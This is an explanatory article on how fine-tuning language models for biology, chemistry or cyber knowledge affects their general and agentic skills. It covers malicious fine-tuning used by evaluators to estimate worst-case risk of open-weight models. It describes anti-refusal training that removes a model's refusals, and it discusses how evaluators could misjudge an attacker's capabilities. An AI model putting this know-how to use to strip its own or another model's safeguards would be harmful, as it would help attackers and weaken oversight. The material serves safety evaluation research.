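# Loss of general reasoning and agentic skill after fine-tuning for biology, chemistry or cyber knowledge

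## What domain fine-tuning is and why evaluators use it

Domain fine-tuning means further training an existing language model on material from one field, such as biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. Companies mostly do it to get a better assistant for that field. Evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities do it to learn how much harm a determined attacker could do with a model after altering it, because the most direct way to find out is to make the alterations themselves. Imitating an attacker in this way to estimate a model's worst-case capability is called malicious fine-tuning (MFT).

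Fine-tuning a model heavily on one field may weaken abilities that the training data does not exercise, such as planning, following instructions and using software tools. The specialized model may then answer more questions about viruses or software exploits than the original model but finish fewer whole tasks. An evaluator who does not notice this could misjudge what an attacker could achieve.

### Open weights

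A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that are set during training and determine what text the model produces. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps these numbers private and lets people use the model through an interface the developer controls. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a mid-2026 analysis from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that a closed-model developer can watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards and withdraw the model. A developer that releases the weights permanently loses these controls, because copies sit on private machines that nobody monitors. Open weights also have real benefits, such as private hosting, a base model that no provider can change or retire, and safety research that needs access to the weights.

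So testing only the model as released is not enough. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two open-weight reasoning models, says that attackers could fine-tune them to bypass refusals or optimize them directly for harm, and that the company could not then revoke access. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says more generally that developers have to consider the whole distribution of variants people might produce by fine-tuning a model, editing or pruning its weights, or merging it with another model. Ordinary testing, in which an evaluator sends prompts and reads the replies, gives only a lower bound on the worst case, and the framework treats worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before an open release. These methods are still new, though. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical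 Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, list 16 unsolved technical challenges and note that little research exists on safety tools made for open-weight models.

Fine-tuning evaluations matter more now that open models have improved. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model at the time of testing, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. AISI said it had probably underestimated the open models slightly because it made no special effort at capability elicitation, which means working to get a model's best possible performance on a test. Malicious fine-tuning is one of the more expensive forms of elicitation.

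### The training methods

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the trainer supplies prompts together with example answers, and the model learns to reproduce the answers. An algorithm adjusts the weights so as to minimize

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where x is the prompt, yₜ is the t-th token of the example answer (a token is a word or a fragment of one), and p is the probability that the model assigns to it. This sum makes no distinction between the substance of an answer and its manner. A model that learns from terse textbook answers learns the chemistry and the terseness together. The examples usually come from people or from other models, which makes them off-policy data: text that the model in training would not necessarily have written.

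Continued pretraining uses the same next-token objective on plain domain text such as papers or manuals. The documents come without prompts or example answers, so unless the trainer adds other material, this training includes no practice in following requests or calling tools.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task, a grader scores the results, and the algorithm makes the more successful attempts more probable. The training text is on-policy, meaning that the model wrote it. RL needs tasks with a checkable outcome. The model must also succeed at least occasionally, because when all attempts fail equally, the algorithm has little basis for favoring any of them.

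Low-rank adapters (LoRA) can be combined with any of these methods. The trainer freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to add to them. If W is a weight matrix with d rows and k columns, the adapted model uses W + BA, where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the adapter has 131,072 trainable numbers, less than 1% of the roughly 16.8 million in the full matrix. This makes fine-tuning practical on modest hardware, and if the adapter is kept separate, removing it restores the original model. Training so few parameters can still change the model's behaviour substantially.

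### Two aims of malicious fine-tuning

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), the OpenAI study that introduced the term "malicious fine-tuning", distinguishes between two things an attacker might want, a model that no longer refuses and a model that is more capable in a dangerous field. Discussions of "fine-tuned attackers" often conflate the two, even though there is no reason to expect the same side effects from both.

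Anti-refusal training teaches a model to comply with requests it used to decline. The intended change is in a sense shallow, because the model already has the knowledge. Wallace and colleagues did this with an extra stage of RL that rewarded compliance with unsafe prompts. They report refusal rates near 0% and, after mild tuning of the training settings, no loss on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. This is decent evidence that an attacker can remove refusals with little effort, but weaker evidence that nothing else changed, since GPQA is a question-answering test and does not measure performance on long sequences of actions.

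Training for domain capability has to teach the model something it lacked or make it much better at something it did poorly. That generally takes more data and more training steps, and the data is narrow almost by definition, so if fine-tuning damages general skill, one would expect to see the damage here. Wallace and colleagues also point out that such capability can be a by-product of fine-tuning for ordinary science or security work, so the side effects matter even to people who have no interest in weapons.

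Keeping these aims separate also matters when evaluators compare scores from before and after fine-tuning. The released gpt-oss model scored zero on one set of long-form questions about biological threats only because it refused to answer. If evaluators compared that zero with a specialized model's score, they would credit domain training with a gain that came from removing refusals. A fair baseline is the original model with its refusals removed and nothing else changed. When a score falls after training, evaluators also have to ask whether training erased a skill or only suppressed it.

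### The measuring instruments

Tests in this field range roughly from isolated knowledge to complete tasks, and much of the disagreement about specialized models arises because people looked at different kinds of tests.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) tests knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, describe it as 4,157 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, though some other work uses a set of 3,668. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge, so that the benchmark does not serve as a manual. According to Li and colleagues, a low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but a high score does not show that the model is dangerous, because it may still lack the reasoning ability to combine that knowledge in the necessary sequence of steps.

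*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, which does the same job for general knowledge. It has 15,908 four-choice questions across 57 subjects, and random guessing scores about 25%. Researchers often report MMLU scores before and after fine-tuning to check that the model kept its "general capabilities". MMLU is a poor check for agentic skill, by which I mean the ability to plan, follow instructions, call tools, read their output and recover from errors over many steps.

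In the original set-up, the evaluator compares the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D and takes the most probable letter as its answer. A model could lose the ability to write a coherent plan without any change in its score. Hendrycks and colleagues saw a small version of this problem in GPT-3, which could recite the order of arithmetic operations but got (1 + 1) × 2 wrong.

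IFEval tests whether a model does what the prompt says. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) wrote 541 prompts, each containing one or more of 25 types of instruction that a simple program can verify, such as a minimum word count or an answer entirely in JSON (a structured data format). Strict scoring checks the reply as it stands. Loose scoring also accepts a reply that passes once the program has removed formatting marks or the opening or closing line. If only the strict score falls after fine-tuning, the model may merely have picked up a habit of adding a preamble.

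The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests tool calls, which are requests that a model writes in a fixed format so that other software can carry them out. According to *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026), the scoring covers whether the model picks the right tool, formats the call correctly, fills in the arguments accurately and abstains when no tool fits. Newer versions add tasks that run over several turns. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, found that leading models excelled at single-turn calls but that memory and long-horizon reasoning remained open problems. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) notes that a model can score near the maximum in one of the single-call categories and still fail the multi-turn ones. An overall BFCL average can therefore hide a loss of agentic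 skill.

Evaluators score end-to-end tasks only on whether the model reached the whole goal. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, the model has to find a weakness in a piece of software and exploit it to retrieve a secret string, the flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) assembles 40 such challenges from professional-level competitions. The model issues commands one at a time, reading the output of each before choosing the next, until it submits an answer or runs out of turns. The score is 1 or 0. Cybench also has a guided mode, which splits a challenge into smaller questions. A model that captures the flag only with this help probably had more trouble with planning than with technique, although the questions inevitably reveal some technique too.

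CTFs no longer pose much difficulty for the strongest systems, and *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) describes the standard CTF benchmarks as approaching saturation. According to AISI, even expert-level CTFs test particular skills in isolation, whereas real attacks chain dozens of steps across many machines. Cyber ranges are simulated networks designed to test this chaining. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

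A cyber range comes closer to testing what worries people, but its scores are harder to interpret. GLM-5.2 kept pace with a stronger closed model up to step 11 of that range and then stalled. AISI says the trajectories cannot show whether such stalls come from too little cyber capability or too little agentic capability to sustain a long operation. Biology and chemistry are harder still to evaluate because the complete task ends in a laboratory, so evaluators mostly use written proxies, such as finding the fault in an experimental protocol.

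### The claim in four premises

The worry that fine-tuning makes a specialized model worse at agentic tasks, and so makes test results misleading, combines four claims, though it is usually stated as one.

1. Narrow training lowers general skill.
2. End-to-end tasks depend on that skill.
3. The loss can outweigh the knowledge gained.
4. Evaluators who miss this will misjudge worst-case risk.

Each premise can hold without the next. Fine-tuning might lower a model's IFEval and BFCL scores but have little effect on the tasks that matter, because those tasks are short or because the surrounding software handles most of the planning and formatting. To show that the tasks depend on the lost skill, evaluators need to read failed attempts closely enough to explain why they failed, as well as compare general test scores before and after fine-tuning.

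Even when a task depends on planning, a model that plans a little worse after fine-tuning may well complete more tasks if it has learned a technique it previously lacked. The only direct evidence of the net effect comes from running the original and fine-tuned models on the same end-to-end tasks, with the same tools and number of attempts. A knowledge gain and an instruction-following loss that are reported separately can't be subtracted from each other, because they are in different units.

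A net loss from fine-tuning misleads an evaluator about risk when an attacker could avoid it, either by training more carefully or by using the original model to plan and the specialized one to supply facts. The evaluator's failed attempts then understate the danger. If every realistic attacker would suffer the same loss, the specialized model's poor result is accurate, and an attacker would do better not to fine-tune the model. An evaluator who looks only at knowledge tests can overstate the danger by assuming that a model that answers questions better has also become better at carrying out an attack.

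## Lost, suppressed or hidden: what counts as a loss of skill

In machine learning, forgetting is a drop in performance on earlier abilities caused by later training. Evaluators usually measure it by giving the original model and the specialized model the same test and taking the difference between their average scores. Researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting and have studied them in neural networks since the 1980s.

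This definition covers only scores, not what happened inside the model. A model can score lower while still having the ability, or lose a good deal of ability without its score changing. The second problem is easier because better counting solves most of it.

### Counting item by item

Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 four-choice questions correctly before fine-tuning and 700 afterwards. The average has not moved, but the model may now fail 120 questions that it used to pass and pass 120 that it used to fail. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, object to averages for this reason. Pieces of knowledge are not interchangeable, and a model that forgets one US president does not make up for it by recalling another. They therefore track every question separately and compute two shares:

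F = (questions right before and wrong after) / (all questions)

B = (questions wrong before and right after) / (all questions)

F is forgetting, and B is backward transfer. The change in average accuracy is B − F, so a change near zero may mean that both were small or that both were large and cancelled out.

On a multiple-choice test some of these flips are luck. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the k options. For every lucky guess there are then k − 1 unlucky ones, so a model with accuracy a has guessed its way to a share (1 − a)/(k − 1) of the questions. A question goes from right to wrong by luck when the model guessed it correctly before and misses it after, which gives

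F_chance = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after).

The corrected measure is F minus F_chance, or zero if that is negative. In the example, F_chance is 0.30/3 × 0.30 = 0.03, so forgetting is 9% instead of 12%. Under the same assumptions, the most the model could have forgotten is (k × a_before − 1)/(k − 1), which is 60% here. The model has lost 9 of those 60 points, about 15% of what it knew, even though its average test score did not change.

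The correction is rough. If a model that does not know an answer tends to make the same guess before and after training, luck produces fewer flips than the formula deducts, and the corrected figure is too low. But Harmon and colleagues sampled answers with some randomness, so even an unchanged model would flip now and then. Extra training seems to have barely changed one model in their results, Intellect-2, which newly failed 1.3% of items and newly passed 1.4%. Those rates give some idea of the noise, at least for a strong model.

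The study's most relevant comparison for domain specialization is between the general Qwen2.5 base models and two families their developer made from them by continued pretraining, Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math. Across a collection of public benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter Coder model lost 7.6% of items and gained 6.2%, a net drop of 1.4 points. On logic questions it lost 9.5% and gained 9.7%, which would look like a tiny improvement in the average. The 7-billion-parameter Math model lost 12.9% and gained 6.3% overall, and on liberal-arts questions it lost 20.0% and gained only 1.6%.

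Harmon and colleagues describe forgetting from this kind of training as low to moderate, and milder than earlier research on sequential training would suggest. They also report that larger models forget less. This trend is hard to see in the Coder family's raw totals, which are 6.8%, 7.6%, 8.0% and 6.4% from smallest model to largest. Dividing each total by its ceiling makes the trend clearer, with the smallest model losing about 13% of what it had known and the largest about 9%.

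So the MMLU average can stay the same after biology or cyber fine-tuning even if there is a fairly large change in which questions the model can answer. Evaluators could apply the same method to end-to-end tasks by listing the ones that the original model completed and the specialized model did not. These tasks need no correction for chance, because an agent can't complete them by guessing among four options. Agents' results vary a lot from run to run, however, and with a set as small as Cybench's 40 challenges, an evaluator would need to repeat each task several times before counting a new failure as a loss.

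### Four causes of a lower score

Counting items shows which ones a model fails, but not why. Harmon and colleagues caution that their measure may pick up a failure to elicit knowledge the model still has. There are at least four reasons a specialized model can fail an item it used to pass. Each calls for a different remedy, so it is worth checking for them separately, starting with the easiest checks.

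Refusal is usually the easiest cause of a low score to spot. It explains the released gpt-oss model's zero on questions about biological threats. An evaluator can count refusals separately from wrong answers, then train the refusals out of both the original and specialized models and compare them again. The evaluator needs to repeat the count during the project, because even a small amount of training can change how often a model refuses. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, started with a chat model that refused every harmful request in a benchmark. Training on ten examples reduced its refusal rate to 0%, and training on ten more, with refusals as the answers, raised it back to about 99%.

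A changed output format can look much more like lost knowledge. The model produces the right answer, but in a place or form that the grader does not recognize. When Harmon and colleagues asked a Coder model a plain factual question in chat format, it might reply and then continue into code, sometimes with answers embedded in the code. Under this scoring, the Coder models appeared to have forgotten a great deal. Most of the apparent loss disappeared once the prompt included a few worked examples in the expected format. Models trained heavily on code reasoning had similar trouble. Some answered with a number when the test asked for the letter of an option, and Nemotron Code Reasoning models often put their answers inside Python code. The 7-billion-parameter version newly failed 17.7% of items, but these format problems make that figure difficult to interpret.

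Evaluators can test for a format problem by regrading the same outputs, by hand or with a more tolerant program, or by showing the model the format and rerunning the items. Format errors make an agent fail the task itself, because software cannot execute a malformed tool call. But an attacker could fix these errors with a better prompt or a small program that cleans up the calls, which is much easier than teaching the model to plan.

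A suppressed skill is one the weights still support but the model no longer shows. Evidence of suppression is a small intervention that restores the skill but could not have taught it, such as a new prompt or a short training run on unrelated material. Research on unlearning, which tries to delete hazardous knowledge from a model, has found many such cases. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) found that training on unrelated data could restore almost all of the earlier performance. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) recovered at least 88% of the earlier accuracy for every method it tested on knowledge from pretraining.

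If none of these checks recovers the skill, the remaining explanation is that it was erased. No single test can establish this, because an untried prompt might still elicit the skill. The best available evidence is a comparison of learning speeds. If the specialized model needs as much training to regain the skill as a similar model that never had it needs to learn it, the skill is gone for practical purposes.

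These causes can also occur together. A model may refuse some items, garble the format of others and have truly lost the rest.

### The case of Goedel-Prover-V2

In *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*, Chung, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied a model that seemed to have completely lost its ability to use tools. The model, Goedel-Prover-V2, writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Its developers made it by fine-tuning Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model that handles tools well, on about 1.8 million formal-mathematics examples. After fine-tuning, accuracy on a group of single-turn tool-calling tests in BFCL fell from 89.4% to 4.6%. The fine-tuned model almost never produced a valid tool call, even when the prompt explicitly told it to.

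To see whether the skill would come back, the researchers needed examples of a model using a tool while proving theorems, but no model could supply them. Qwen3-32B could search a library of known theorems, but its Lean proofs passed the checker less than 0.5% of the time, while Goedel-Prover-V2 wrote good proofs but never searched. The researchers had Qwen3-32B do the searching, kept the record of its searches, and had Goedel-Prover-V2 write the final proof. They kept only the records, or traces, whose proof passed the checker and used at least one of the theorems found. From the roughly 18,000 that remained, they picked smaller sets, favouring traces with varied and deeper use of the search tool.

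Supervised fine-tuning of the specialized model on these traces gave the following percentage scores. ProofNet has 186 theorems to prove and miniF2F has 244, and a theorem counts as solved if at least one of 32 attempts succeeds.

| Test | Original model | Specialized model | After 100 traces | After 1,000 | After 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, single-turn calls | 89.44 | 4.56 | 83.83 | 83.50 | 80.21 |
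| BFCL, making no call when no tool fits | 80.00 | 95.83 | 21.67 | 36.25 | 49.17 |
| BFCL, basic multi-turn tasks | 63.50 | 0.00 | 17.50 | 27.50 | 9.50 |
| ProofNet | 13.44 | 21.51 | 25.81 | 27.96 | 27.96 |
| miniF2F | 14.34 | 84.02 | 81.97 | 82.79 | 85.25 |

Training on a hundred traces brought single-turn tool calling back to within six points of the original model's score, and larger sets gave no further improvement. The traces contained only searches for theorems, whereas BFCL tests calls to different tools, such as weather services and databases.

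The effects on proving theorems were smaller and more mixed. On ProofNet, the model went from 40 solved problems to 48. On miniF2F, it went from 205 to 200, a drop small enough to be noise, and the model trained on all 18,000 traces solved 208. The researchers repeated the procedure on a later version of Goedel-Prover-V2 that had also gone through reinforcement learning on Lean problems. That model's miniF2F score fell more, from 214 to 203, and training on larger sets of traces recovered very little of the loss.

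The ProofNet gain is relevant to whether end-to-end tasks depend on general skill. Of the 48 problems solved after the repair, 36 had a proof that used at least one theorem the specialized model never named in its attempts without the search tool. The specialized model had plenty of mathematical skill but could not look up theorems it lacked. An evaluator who tested it in that state would have missed about a sixth of the problems it could solve after a brief repair.

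In the second row of the table, the specialized model appears to be better than the original at recognizing when no tool fits, but only because it hardly ever called one. After training on 100 traces, it called a tool nearly every time one was available, probably because every trace included a call. Multi-turn performance, in the third row, is much closer to what evaluators mean by agentic skill. It recovered to 17.5% with 100 traces and to 27.5% at best, against 63.5% for the original model. It is therefore quite misleading to say that the model's agentic skill was restored to 83.8%, because that figure covers only writing single tool calls.

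Chung and colleagues had first tried a method that needs no training. They interpolated between the weights of Qwen3-32B and Goedel-Prover-V2 in steps of 10%, in the hope that some blend would have both skills. As the share of Qwen3-32B grew, tool calls returned but theorem proving got worse, and no blend was good at both. Harmon and colleagues also got disappointing results when they averaged Qwen2.5-Coder with its base model, and they suspect that the two sets of weights had drifted too far apart.

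The failed interpolation is not evidence that the skill was erased. A model halfway between two good sets of weights can be bad regardless of what either original contains. A short training run also recovered single-turn calls from the same specialized weights, with little harm to theorem proving.

### Why an intact ability might stop showing

Zheng and colleagues introduced the term "spurious forgetting" for a drop in performance that does not reflect a loss of knowledge. They divide task performance into underlying knowledge and "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a particular task. They claim that new training often disrupts task alignment but leaves the underlying knowledge mostly intact.

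The researchers tested this on a model trained from scratch, so that they could control which facts it learned. They trained it on short biographies of 100,000 invented people, then on questions about them, and finally on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of that final training, accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to around 10%. At every stage, the researchers retrained a copy of the model on the questions about half of the original material and tested it on the other half. Its accuracy on this test was close to 100% early in the new training and still 96% at the end. The model must have kept those facts all along, because the retraining data did not contain the answers to the test questions.

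Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, offer a mechanism for such a collapse. In their account, questions about different people share most of their structure (they all ask for a home town, say), so the model represents them in similar ways internally. When training pushes the new questions towards new answers, it drags the old ones along. In a simplified model of memory, the internal representation h of an old fact moves, to a first approximation, according to

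dh/dt = −α × δ,

where α is the degree of structure that the questions share and δ is the average error signal from the new facts. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on the particular old fact. All the old facts therefore shift together and remain distinguishable from one another, but the new answers now outcompete the old ones. Alongside this common shift, training makes small changes specific to each fact, and these accumulate into a slow erosion that is a real loss.

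The theory makes a prediction that the researchers could check in OLMo 2 1B, a small pretrained language model. If one common shift hides the old facts, subtracting it should bring them back. They fine-tuned the model on new facts until it stopped recalling many old ones. Then they broke the change in each weight matrix into components and removed the largest, so that the edited matrix was

W_edited = W_before + ΔW − σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ,

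where ΔW is the whole change from fine-tuning and σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ is its largest component. Most of the lost recall returned, whereas removing a random component of the same size had no effect. The edit also cost the model some of the new facts, though it did better than simply rewinding the training would have done: once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than the unedited model had at the same accuracy on the new ones.

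An older explanation, from Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, puts the trouble earlier, at the point where the model works out what kind of task it faces. In Harmon and colleagues' summary, fine-tuning skews this implicit inference and does not erase capabilities. One can express the idea as

p(y | x) = Σₜ p(t | x) × p(y | x, t),

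where x is the prompt, y the output and t a possible task. The second factor is how well the model performs each task, and the first is how likely it is to treat the prompt as that task. Narrow fine-tuning may leave the second factor alone and push the first so far towards the training task that the model treats nearly everything as an instance of it. A prompt that looks unlike the fine-tuning data should then restore the old ability, and Palit and colleagues cite the same work as showing that a different prompt can do so.

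This explanation only partly fits Goedel-Prover-V2. The model behaved much as it would if it treated every prompt as a request for a bare proof. But directly instructing it to use the tool did not change its behaviour, so if skewed inference was the cause, the skew was too strong for ordinary prompting to overcome. Evaluators who try only a few prompt variations could wrongly rule out suppression in a case like this.

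### Does quick recovery prove that the skill survived?

Fast recovery through training could also mean that the model lost the skill and quickly relearned it. Qwen3-32B is a capable model with broad knowledge of code and structured text. A specialized model derived from it that kept most of this knowledge might learn tool calling from a hundred good examples, even if the earlier training had erased the skill completely.

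Chung and colleagues give three reasons to think the skill was suppressed rather than lost. Recovery levels off at about 100 traces, whereas a model learning from scratch should keep improving with more data. The skill also transfers from the Lean traces to BFCL, which uses a different format. In the interpolation experiment, blended models begin to mention tools well before they can call them, which suggests that some knowledge of tools remained.

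I find these arguments weaker than the paper's confident conclusion implies. The researchers went through the 100 traces 128 times to keep the total amount of training roughly equal across the sets, so "a hundred examples" understates the retraining, which involved 12,800 presentations. The formats are also closer than the paper says, since the prompt in its appendix specifies tool calls as JSON objects inside a pair of tags, and BFCL also uses JSON. The blended models contain some of the original model's weights, so their mentions of tools are poor evidence about what survived in the specialized model. Qwen3-32B wrote the tool-use portions of the traces, so the specialized model was learning to imitate the model whose skill it had supposedly kept.

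The transfer to unfamiliar tools still counts for something, and suppression is probably a large part of the story. A control could settle the matter better: give the same 100 traces to a model with comparable pretraining and no previous training in tool use. Psychologists have measured memory this way since the nineteenth century, by asking how much less effort it takes to relearn forgotten material than to learn it the first time. For a language model, the saving would be

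saving = 1 − (training needed to restore the skill) / (training needed to teach it to the control).

A value near 1 would mean the skill was almost entirely intact, and a value near 0 would mean it was gone. Intermediate values seem likely, in which case the skill would be partly lost and partly suppressed.

Some other methods avoid the problem of relearning. If a new prompt brings a skill back, the weights have not changed, so the model cannot have relearned it. Subtracting a component of the weight change, as Palit and colleagues did, adds no new information about the old facts. Recovery through training on unrelated data is a little less conclusive, but it is still hard to explain as relearning.

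The biography experiment is just as convincing about facts, but it applies less well to agentic skill. Researchers can retrain a model on some facts and test it on others, because the facts are separate. They can't divide a skill such as recovering from an error in this way, because practice on one set of tasks also teaches the model how to handle the rest. In addition, the model in that experiment had lost the ability to apply its knowledge to a task, and the researchers restored this ability by training it on questions about tens of thousands of people. The result shows that the knowledge survived, but not how much of the ability to use it did, and that ability is what is in doubt when a specialized model still knows its chemistry or its exploits but can no longer carry out a plan.

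An evaluator estimating what an attacker could do, though, may not need to settle whether the repair recovered a skill the model still had or taught it again. The attacker cares about what resources the repair takes and how much of the skill it restores.

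## How narrow training changes behaviour it was never aimed at

How much repair a model needs after fine-tuning depends on how much the training changed it. Trainers control much of that change through their choice of data and settings, but some of it seems unavoidable when a model has to learn something new.

### Shared weights and missing signals

A language model uses one set of weights for everything it does. The matrices that help it write a tool call also help it answer a chemistry question, so a trainer cannot simply adjust the chemistry part. Fine-tuning proceeds in small steps. At each step the algorithm takes a batch of domain examples, works out the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and moves the weights the opposite way:

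θ_new = θ − η × g_domain,

where θ stands for the weights, g_domain is the gradient on the domain examples, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. To a first approximation, the effect on an absent task such as tool calling is

change in L_tools ≈ −η × (g_tools · g_domain),

where L_tools is the loss on tool calling and g_tools is its gradient. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, tool calling improves along with the chemistry. If they point in opposing directions, it gets worse. The algorithm never calculates g_tools, because the batch contains no tool calls, so nothing in the training corrects the damage.

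A fine-tuning step is more likely to harm a skill the model has already learned well. Earlier training brought the loss on that skill close to a minimum, where g_tools is nearly zero and the formula above predicts almost no change. The next term in the approximation then dominates. It depends on how steeply the loss curves upwards around the minimum and can't be negative there, so a step either leaves the skill unchanged or harms it.

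Over thousands of training steps, small changes add up to a drift in behaviour. Suppose a model trains on biology questions that are each followed by a paragraph of prose. Every example makes the model more likely to open a reply with prose and, because probabilities sum to 1, less likely to open with something else, such as a plan or a tool call. The change begins on biology prompts but spreads to others because the model uses the same weights for all of them. In an extreme case, Goedel-Prover-V2 almost stopped calling tools after training on formal proofs.

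In a 1989 chapter on networks that learn one task after another, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem and called it catastrophic interference. Robert French, in a 1999 article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, called it catastrophic forgetting, as most researchers now do.

In *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Model Tuning*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) found that Llama2-7B's performance fell further when the new training data looked less like what the model had learned before. After training on general instructions, the model scored 40.5% on MMLU. Further training on Open-Platypus, another instruction set, lowered the score to 33.5%, while training on a more distant text-simplification task lowered it to 23.3%. Guessing would score 25%, so part of the larger drop may have come from the model no longer answering in the expected form.

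The subject matter of the training data alone is a poor guide to which skills will get worse. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama3-8B-Instruct on LIMO, a small set of mathematics problems with worked solutions, lowered its scores in all 14 subject groups of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Scores fell by 12% in engineering, 5–6% in physics and chemistry, and only 0.3% in history, although history has the least to do with mathematics.

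### Distance from the original model on the new task

Evaluators can't measure drift on every old task, because the list of things a language model can do has no end. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found a measure that needs only prompts from the new task. It is a KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ_y π₀(y | x) × ln( π₀(y | x) / π(y | x) ),

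where π₀ is the original model, π is the specialized model, x is a prompt and y runs over the possible replies. The researchers average this over the new task's prompts. The result is zero if the two models behave identically, and it becomes large if the specialized model has nearly stopped giving replies that the original often gave.

They arrived at this measure by asking why SFT and RL have such different side effects. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, using both methods with the same prompts, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. The RL reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. Because training settings affect both learning and forgetting, they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method reached. For the language models, they measured forgetting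 on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU and IFEval.

As accuracy on the new task rose, the older scores barely moved with RL but fell with SFT. In mathematics, even a small gain from SFT came with a sharp loss. In chemistry and tool use, the older skills held up fairly well at first, then declined quickly as the model approached its highest accuracy on the new task. An evaluator who trains for the last few points of domain accuracy may therefore cause most of the loss in older skills for a small part of the gain.

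Shenfeld and Pari's team needed many complete training runs to compare possible explanations, so they used a toy version. They trained a small network to classify pictures of clothing and to tell whether handwritten digits were odd or even, then trained it further on the digits alone. Here, KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, and SFT and RL runs fell on the same curve. The size of the change in the weights accounted for 34% to 58%, depending on how they measured it. For the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%. The researchers attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates, but other causes could also contribute.

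A small example shows how two models can be equally accurate and yet differ a great deal in how far they have moved. Suppose the original model has three possible replies to a question. Replies A and B are both correct and have probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, and a wrong reply has probability 0.2. One way to reach a perfect score is to drop the wrong reply and rescale the others to sum to 1, which gives A 0.625 and B 0.375. The cost is

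0.625 × ln(0.625 / 0.5) + 0.375 × ln(0.375 / 0.3) = ln(1 / 0.8) ≈ 0.22 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Another way is to train on B alone until the model always gives it:

1 × ln(1 / 0.3) ≈ 1.20 nats.

Both models now score 100%, but training on B alone moved the model more than five times as far.

These figures use the reverse divergence, KL(π ‖ π₀), which accounted for 93% of the variation in the toy setting. The forward divergence is infinite here because both trained models assign the wrong reply a probability of exactly zero, which real training never quite does. If each model instead assigns 1% to the wrong reply, and the model trained on B also assigns 1% to A, the forward divergences are 0.43 and 2.20 nats, so the ranking is the same.

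RL tends to find a solution close to the original model because it trains on the model's own replies. If replies A and B are both correct, the model keeps producing them in roughly their original proportions, while the reward removes the wrong replies. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, for a simplified case, that keeping only the correct samples gives the smallest reverse KL divergence from the original model of any distribution with perfect accuracy. SFT moves the model towards whatever replies the training examples contain. If the textbook's author happened to write B, the model loses A, even though A was correct and the model originally produced it more often.

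Further experiments suggest that the training text matters more than the algorithm. Training only on the model's own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as full RL. A method that also learned from wrong answers, but took its examples from outside the model, behaved like SFT. In the toy setting, SFT on labels chosen to minimize the divergence caused less forgetting than RL.

The evidence that RL spares general skill comes from tasks that the model could already partly do, so it may not carry over to dangerous-capability evaluations that test facts the model has never encountered. If the original model gives correct replies a total probability s, a perfectly accurate model must have a KL divergence from it of at least ln(1/s). This minimum is 0.22 nats when s is 0.8, but 6.9 nats when s is 0.001. At that lower probability, the model would also need about a thousand attempts for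 each success, so RL would hardly get started.

The language models in these experiments had only three billion parameters, and the researchers say they do not know whether the relationship holds in frontier models. They also cannot explain in detail why a large shift on the new task would disrupt old ones. KL divergence is best used as a warning sign, alongside direct tests of the skills that matter.

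### Tokens that contradict a confident model

KL divergence gives one figure for a whole model. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, tried to identify the individual training tokens that do the damage. They look at two quantities for each token: the probability the model gave it, and the entropy of the model's prediction,

H = −Σ_v P(v) × ln P(v),

where v runs over the vocabulary. Entropy is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one token and high when it spreads it over many.

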